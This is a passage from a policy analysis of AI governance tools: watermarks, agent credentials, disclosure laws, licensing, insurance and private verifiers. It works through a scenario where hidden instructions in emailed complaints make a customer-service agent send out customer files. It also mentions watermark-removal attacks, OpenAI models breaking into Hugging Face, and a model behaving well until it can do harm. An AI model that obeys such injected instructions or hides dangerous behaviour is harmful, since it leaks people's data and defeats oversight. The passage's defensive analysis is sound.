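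If a student then rewrites half the words, the count falls to 120. A count that high would occur by chance about 3 times in 1,000, so a university that used this threshold on 100,000 honest essays would wrongly accuse about 300 students. A longer text makes up for the editing. With 800 words and the same 60 per cent favoured, the count is 480 against an expected 400, which is again nearly six standard deviations. This fits a 2023 experiment by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, in which a detector with a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 needed about 800 tokens (words or parts of words) on average to recognise watermarked text that people had thoroughly paraphrased. A watermark is therefore much more useful for a long report than for a social media post.

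Image watermarks usually survive cropping and compression, but do badly against deliberate attempts to remove them. In *UnMarker* (2025), Kassis and Hengartner attacked several kinds of watermark without knowing how each one worked. Afterwards, even the most robust kind was detectable in only 43 per cent of the images. Adler and colleagues note that users of open-weight models can sometimes just delete the watermarking code.

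Watermarks are still useful for the large amount of AI content that nobody tries to disguise. But they don't help against a thousand fake accounts reposting a politician's genuine speech, because the speech is authentic and the accounts deceive people about how many others agree with it.

### Standards and legal duties

The basic tools for signing credentials are mature, but the standards for agents are much newer. The Model Context Protocol, which is widely used to connect agents to outside tools, originally had no authentication. Its developers have since adopted OAuth 2.1, which lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. South finds that this works well for an agent inside one company, but may not work well for agents that operate across organisations, run unattended for long periods or serve several people with different permissions.

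*AgentDID* (2026) proposes a richer credential, in which an issuer signs a statement about an agent's abilities, including its scores on standard tests. The shop could learn that somebody had tested Ana's agent, but the scores would mean little if the developer had since replaced the model. *Threat Model for Decentralized Credentials* (2026), from the web standards body W3C, was still a draft in June. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that some of the standards it describes may be out of date by the time people read it.

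Legal duties have advanced further for content than for agents. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It also requires developers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it, although the July amendment gave systems already on the market longer to comply. China has required visible and hidden labels since September 2025. California's rules for large AI companies took effect in August 2026, and from January 2027 the state will also require large platforms to show users any origin records they find. These laws may be harder to enforce than to pass. California has had a law since 2018 that requires operators of certain bots to disclose them, and DiResta found no reported case of its enforcement.

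No general law in the EU or the United States requires an agent to prove whom it is acting for. Yet most American states recognise contracts made by software, even if no person reviewed them, so Ana could be bound by her agent's purchases. EU governments must offer people a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet could supply the first link in Ana's chain of signatures, but its use is voluntary.

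### Surveillance, exclusion and control by a few issuers

Critics worry that systems built to catch bots will end up tracking people. EFF, an American digital rights group, points out that where privacy law is weak, websites face few limits on what they can ask holders of a digital ID to reveal. Zero-knowledge proofs let people answer only the question asked, but they cannot stop a shop from asking for a name too. AVPA, which represents companies that check people's ages, replies that independent audits can confirm that a system protects anonymity. AVPA's members sell these systems, but audits would at least expose a company that broke its promises. Estonia goes further and lets citizens see who has looked at their data.

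Audits offer less protection against a later change of purpose. The United States created Social Security numbers in 1936 to keep pension records, but banks, tax officials and universities came to rely on them too. Similarly, a credential that Ana gets to prove she is not a bot could become a condition of renting a flat. A law could restrict what the credential may be used for, but a later legislature could relax that law.

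Some people would be unable to get a credential. About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite. Biometric checks can exclude others, such as manual workers whose fingerprints have worn down. In India, failures of the national identity system have reportedly kept eligible people from receiving food rations. Supporters reply that a credential that doesn't require documents could help people whom banks and websites now turn away. It would help them only if services accepted it and offered a human alternative when it failed.

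A personhood credential would let a dissident post without giving her name, which is far better for her than having to show a website her passport. But she has to trust cryptography that she probably cannot check, her government might stop her from getting a credential, and readers might dismiss whatever she posted without one. These risks are a strong reason to keep credentials optional for ordinary discussion. In a survey that DiResta conducted with a Washington research centre, more than 75 per cent of Americans said they would use credentials for financial or medical services, but only about 25 per cent for social media.

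The issuers would have considerable power too. World, which scans people's irises and was co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, has faced investigations and suspensions in several countries over its handling of biometric data. In October 2026 it launched tools for banks and AI agents, according to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026). If one company's credential became necessary for both banking and running an agent, losing it could shut a person out of much of ordinary life. The 2024 proposal that DiResta co-wrote would rely on several competing issuers to prevent this. But with more issuers, more companies would hold sensitive data, and one person could get more duplicate credentials and pose as many people. A public consultation might reasonably accept only two or three issuers to keep the vote fair, while a discussion forum could accept twenty,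 or let people in without any credential.

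## Using the tools together

A signed delegation can prove that Ana's agent bought two mixers when she had allowed one, but she gets her money back only if somebody owes her a refund and can pay it. Lawmakers have begun to combine several tools in one statute. The bill that became Connecticut's AI law of 2026 covered outside checks on AI models, embedded identifying data in some media, and age checks on social platforms, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026).

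### How the tools support one another

A licensing authority can make insurance a condition of the licence. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, points out that drivers, contractors and nuclear operators already have to show that they can pay for the harm they might cause. Suppose Larch must carry $500 million of cover. It files the policy with its application, and the insurer has to warn the authority 30 days before cancelling. If Larch can't replace the policy, its licence lapses.

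This makes judgment-proof developers buy insurance that they would otherwise have little reason to buy. It also makes the insurer's conditions much harder to ignore, because a developer that loses its cover has to stop work. But it gives insurers a veto. If nobody will sell $500 million of cover, the condition bans Larch's model even though no official has found it dangerous.

Insurers need to know how often AI systems fail, and a government can collect that information by making developers report incidents. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending bill, would give frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model. But the reports would be confidential, and Congress would get only anonymised totals once a year, starting in 2028.

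Incident totals alone are not much use to an insurer setting a premium. Twelve incidents in a year would mean a risk of 1.2 per cent if 1,000 companies were using similar systems, but 0.012 per cent if 100,000 were. The insurer would need to know how many companies were using them and which safeguards had failed. The government could give licensed insurers coded records that leave out the developer's name, but there are so few frontier developers that an insurer might guess which one a record described.

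Developers will report more candidly if victims can't use the reports in court, but then victims lose evidence they may need to win compensation. One compromise would protect the report and leave the underlying logs available to a court. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) thinks the bill is a step forward but does not provide for records made at the time of events, so oversight would begin too late.

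Good logs also make liability more effective. They help victims identify the responsible company more often, so courts have less need to multiply damages to make up for companies that escape liability.

Consent records can limit what a licensed system does with personal data. A patient might let doctors use her lung scan for her treatment until June, but not let anyone use it to train a model. The hospital could store these terms with the scan, and the licence could require the hospital's AI system to check them before opening the scan and to log each use. An inspector could then compare a sample of uses with the terms. This would not work for a post that a developer scraped from the web, because it has no consent record attached.

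### Licensing the people who check

All these arrangements depend on somebody who can judge whether a model is safe. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield would leave much of that judgment to private companies, in what she calls regulatory markets. The state would set a required outcome, such as no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a model helps to kill 50 people. It would license several independent verification organisations, which would each design their own tests, and Larch would have to pay one of them to oversee it. A verifier with a quicker or more accurate test would attract customers, and the state could revoke the licence of one that kept approving dangerous models.

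The case for this approach, in Weil's summary, is that private verifiers work more closely with the technology than officials do, and that competition should push them to keep improving their tests. Fathom, the nonprofit promoting the idea, compares it to financial auditing and product certification.

Connecticut has gone furthest. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) sets up a pilot, running from July 2027 to June 2030, in which up to five verifiers can issue certificates to developers that choose to take part. If someone sues a certified developer over an injury or damaged property, the developer can show the court its certificate, provided the certificate covers that kind of harm. It can't use the certificate against the state's attorney general, or at all if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a correction that the verifier required. Virginia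 has asked a state commission to study the idea. California's SB 813, which would have protected certified developers against liability, failed this session.

The FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for developers that, over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire a licensed verifier and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hide unfavorable findings. A developer that broke these rules could owe up to $1 million a day for each violation.

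If a verifier thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Unlike the unpublished federal framework, this process would give developers written reasons and a way to go to court. Officials might still use other powers, such as the export-control law used for the June letter to Anthropic.

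The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). OpenAI supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). In August, Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models. By mid-September no AI bill had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The bill would also stop states from adding their own duties on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and its sponsors are targeting California's SB 53, among other laws.

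Neither law fully follows Hadfield's design, because neither requires the state to set a precise outcome. Connecticut asks each verifier to propose its own definition of acceptable risk, which officials then approve. The FRONTIER Act considers mitigation acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion of benefits and had a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model could pass. Many people would refuse that gamble, and it seems strange to let a private company accept it on their behalf.

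### Weil's case for insurers as verifiers

In July 2026 Weil proposed a way around the conflict of interest that would arise if developers chose and paid their own verifiers. Suppose Larch pays its verifier $5 million a year, and the verifier finds a serious fault. If the verifier insists on a repair, there is a 40 per cent chance that Larch will hire someone else, which works out to an average loss of $2 million in the first year. If the verifier stays quiet, there is a 2 per cent chance of an accident, after which it would lose a licence worth $20 million, so its average loss is only $400,000.

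Under Weil's proposal, the law would require Larch to buy liability insurance, and the insurer would do the checking. If the accident would use up a $500 million policy, an insurer that ignored the fault would expect to lose $10 million. Even if the insurer also makes $5 million a year from Larch and runs the same risk of losing the business, it does better by insisting that Larch fix the fault.

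Weil's historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, an American product certifier that supporters of private verification often cite. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest advice about electricity because they paid when buildings burned down. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, which looks like the conflict of interest Weil complains about. He thinks the arrangement works because a faulty toaster mostly endangers the people who buy it, so they want a certificate they can trust. Larch's customers have less reason to care if its model attacks a stranger's computers.

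Under this plan, officials would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, but would not need to judge models themselves. Insurers could hire the same experts a verifier would use, or hire the verifier itself. They would charge more to cover a model that was hard to evaluate, which would reward developers for being transparent. A new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would trigger a new assessment, so insurers would not have to set prices years in advance.

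Supporters of verification can reply that the state would police the verifiers. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and to disclose their funding. They would lose their licences if models they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had spotted the problem and the developer had failed to act. Weil answers that a government able to second-guess verifiers would need them much less. The bill partly supports his argument, since an official would have to find every element of a verifier's plan adequate before licensing the verifier.

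Catching a lenient verifier may be easier than judging a model from scratch, though. The bill would let officials order a repeat assessment to validate an earlier one. If they had a second verifier repeat one assessment in ten, and the second always found the fault the first had hidden, hiding it would cost the first verifier another $2 million on average. That would be enough to make honesty the better choice in Larch's case. The check would fail if both verifiers were lenient, or if both used a test that missed the fault.

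Another reply is that developers choose their insurers too. Schwarcz and Wolff found that a thorough cyber insurer could lose customers to a less thorough one. Weil expects an insurer that charges too little to lose money on claims, and it probably would if the accidents happened every year. But if an accident happens once in 50 years, a careless insurer could make money for decades before paying for one.

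The size of the policy also matters. If the policy were for $50 million instead of $500 million, Larch's insurer would expect to lose only $1 million by ignoring the fault, less than the $2 million it risks by insisting. The same is true of an insurer that sells a $500 million policy and passes nine-tenths of the risk to other companies, unless those companies do their own checks.

Weil accepts that a premium will not reflect the most extreme dangers, since the insurer pays nothing above the policy limit. He would therefore make insurers disclose their assessments and pay for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks the premium leaves out. He also argues that many precautions, such as better protection against theft and closer monitoring of agents, would prevent some disasters as well as ordinary claims. That seems right for a stolen model, but less so for a model that behaves well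 until it has a chance to do something terrible, because such a model would produce no small claims to learn from.

Weil is less convincing on cost. He says that if a developer has to slow down because it can't afford the premium, the system is working. That is true if the premium is high because the model is dangerous, but if insurers charge more because they don't understand the model, the public may lose a useful product for no good reason.

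Trout shares Weil's preference, and says that other market schemes seem to recreate what insurance already has, namely experienced companies and settled rules. Trout works for an AI insurer, while Fathom says it takes no donations from corporations, including frontier developers. The two approaches could be combined, because an insurer could hire a state-licensed verifier. Weil thinks this would take only an amendment to the FRONTIER Act, which does not currently require insurance. The amendment would be worth trying for losses that insurers can pay. For larger losses, the government would still have to employ people who could judge the quality of the assessment.

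### Where the tools conflict

A licence can weaken liability if a developer can use it as a defence. Suppose a $1 million safeguard would prevent $10 million of expected harm but isn't on the verifier's checklist. A developer that has to pay for the harm will buy the safeguard, but one that is fully protected from liability has no financial reason to, and its insurer has no reason to ask for it. Weil makes this objection to SB 813. Developers can fairly answer that they should know their legal obligations in advance, and that few would volunteer for verification without some reward. Connecticut's rule is a sensible compromise, since a jury can treat the certificate as evidence of care and still find that the developer should have done more.

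The FRONTIER Act would instead protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few companies might take the job, because one disaster could bankrupt them. But the bill would leave verifiers with very little to lose in court, which is the weakness Weil wants insurance to fix.

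A government backstop can interfere with prices in a similar way. If the state pays everything above $500 million, the insurer charges the same whether the worst accident would cost $1 billion or $1 trillion. Trout counts even the prospect of a bailout, without a formal promise, among the things that distort a company's incentives. An authority could make up for this by imposing its own conditions on the largest risks, but it could not use the premium to work out what those conditions should be.

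Authentication and privacy conflict because proving who acted usually means keeping a record. Connecticut's bill, as the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research described it in April, required platforms to delete the data they collected for an age check immediately after the attempt, unless another law made them keep it. This protects a teenager whose passport would otherwise sit on a server for years. But if her parents later sue, the platform may have trouble proving that it checked. It could keep a signed note that a check took place and whether she passed, without her birth date or documents. A fraud investigator would want more evidence, and lawmakers have to decide how much more is worth the risk of a leak.

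Private oversight could also leave the government with less expertise. Verifiers and insurers would recruit from the same small group of people as the public testing body, and could probably pay more. After ten years, officials might be unable to tell when a verifier's report was wrong. The FRONTIER Act would give them access to the evidence behind each report, but it would exempt the reports from freedom of information requests. Outside researchers would see only a redacted version. A government that wants to stay able to judge these reports would need to run some tests itself, even if a verifier could run them more cheaply.

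The most worrying conflict arises when the tools look separate but rely on the same evidence. Suppose a licensing authority, an insurer and a hospital each test a model, and each test misses 20 per cent of dangerous models. If the tests are independent, a dangerous model gets past all three less than 1 per cent of the time (0.2³). If all three instead rely on a certificate from one verifier with the same miss rate, a dangerous model gets past them 20 per cent of the time. The verifier's mistake leaves the hospital with a dangerous product and the insurer with too little money for the claims, and a patient who sues faces a company that can cite the certificate in its defence.

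This danger is realistic because good tests are scarce. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Three different tests would cost more and might all miss the same problems. Some of the money would be better spent on checks that don't depend on predicting a model's behaviour, such as limits on what it can access and logs of what it does.

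### A leak at 1,000 companies

Suppose a small firm called Fennel builds a customer-service agent on Larch's model and sells it to 1,000 companies, each with records on 5,000 people. A criminal emails every company a complaint containing hidden instructions. At each company, the agent follows the instructions and sends back the customer file. Each company loses $200,000 on investigators, letters to customers and lost sales, for a total of $200 million. Fennel has $5 million in assets and a $25 million insurance policy.

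A frontier licence would probably not have prevented this. Fennel didn't train a frontier model, and an authority testing Larch's model for catastrophic abilities might not try it on customer complaints. The loss is also far below the $1 billion of property damage in the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk. A licence for agents that handle personal records would be more useful, because the authority could require a test against hidden instructions. After the leak, the authority could also order Fennel to switch the agent off everywhere, which would protect companies the criminal had not yet reached.

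Authentication might have prevented the leak. Fennel could have required a named employee to sign off before the agent sent out more than 100 records. Suppose this would have cost Fennel $400,000 a year and cut the annual chance of the leak from 2 to 1 per cent, and no further because some employees would approve any request. It would have saved society an average of $2 million a year, but only $250,000 of that would have gone to Fennel's insurer and $50,000 to Fennel's owners. Even if the insurer had passed on its whole saving through a lower premium, the requirement would have cost Fennel more than it saved.

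Here a licence and insurance could have worked better together than apart. If the licence had required $100 million of cover, the sign-off would have saved the insurer $1 million a year, and a discount of that size would have persuaded Fennel. The insurer could also have refused to cover the agent without the sign-off. The policy would have cost at least $1,000 a year for each of Fennel's customers, and probably several times that, because all the claims would arrive at once. Some customers would have decided they didn't need an agent.

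Consent records could have made the leak smaller. Suppose 2 million of the 5 million people were former customers who had withdrawn their permission. If the companies had deleted those people's data on time, the criminal would have got data on only 3 million people. The consent records could also have blocked the transfer, but only if the database had checked them before releasing the file.

After the leak, the logs should show that Fennel's agent sent the files, which version it was running and whether a company had switched off a safeguard, but they are unlikely to identify the criminal. Fennel and its insurer can pay at most $30 million, or $30,000 per company. If Larch was partly at fault, its contract may limit Fennel's claim to a year's fees. The remaining $170 million or so falls on the 1,000 companies and their own insurers, and a company whose cyber policy excludes AI may have to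 bear nearly all its loss. A Connecticut certificate would probably not matter in a lawsuit over lost sales, because courts there may consider it only in cases about injury or property damage.

None of the tools covers the loss to the people in the files. A stranger may now know that someone has debts or buys medicine for depression, and withdrawing consent can't undo that. American courts often reject claims from people who can't show that anyone has misused their data, and a liability insurer pays only what its policyholder owes. If each of the 3 million remaining customers would have paid $20 to keep their records private, they have lost $60 million in total, which may never appear in any claim. Insurers and officials who judged the accident by its claims would underestimate the harm, and would set premiums too low and safety rules too weak for the next agent.

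### Six harms compared

The leak combined data misuse with crime. The tools would perform differently against other kinds of harm.

| Harm | Insurance | Consent | Licensing | Authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine malfunction | Strong, because frequent claims show insurers which products fail | Weak, because customers can't foresee a particular fault when they accept the terms | Moderate, because tests catch common faults but delay many harmless products | Moderate, because logs show whose system failed but don't prevent the failure |
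| Data misuse | Moderate, because a policy can pay for lawsuits but can't restore privacy | Strong when a company asks the person directly, weak for scraped data or data about other people | Moderate, because an authority can inspect records and require deletion | Mixed, because checks keep strangers out but create more personal data to steal |
| Impersonation | Moderate, because a policy that covers fraud can replace stolen money | Weak, because it makes a fake unlawful but an impostor won't ask | Weak, because impostors can use models they have already downloaded | Strong, because an impostor lacks the victim's key unless he has stolen it |
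| Criminal misuse | Weak, because the criminal buys no policy and the developer may not be liable | Very weak, because criminals ignore refusals | Moderate, because an authority can hold back a dangerous model but can't recall published weights | Moderate, because fake accounts become expensive but a real name doesn't reveal a person's plans |
| Catastrophe | Weak as compensation, because the loss exceeds any policy, though an insurer's inspections may help | Very weak for individuals, because one refusal would bind everyone, though elected bodies can decide | Potentially the strongest, because it can act before irreversible harm, but only if the tests work | Weak, because it controls who can use a model but not what the model does |
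| Diffuse social harm | Very weak, because few victims can prove a loss that an insurer would have to pay | Weak, because users can't consent for everyone else affected | Moderate, because officials can consider the whole public but may disagree about what counts as harm | Moderate, because it limits armies of fake accounts but not misleading posts by real people |
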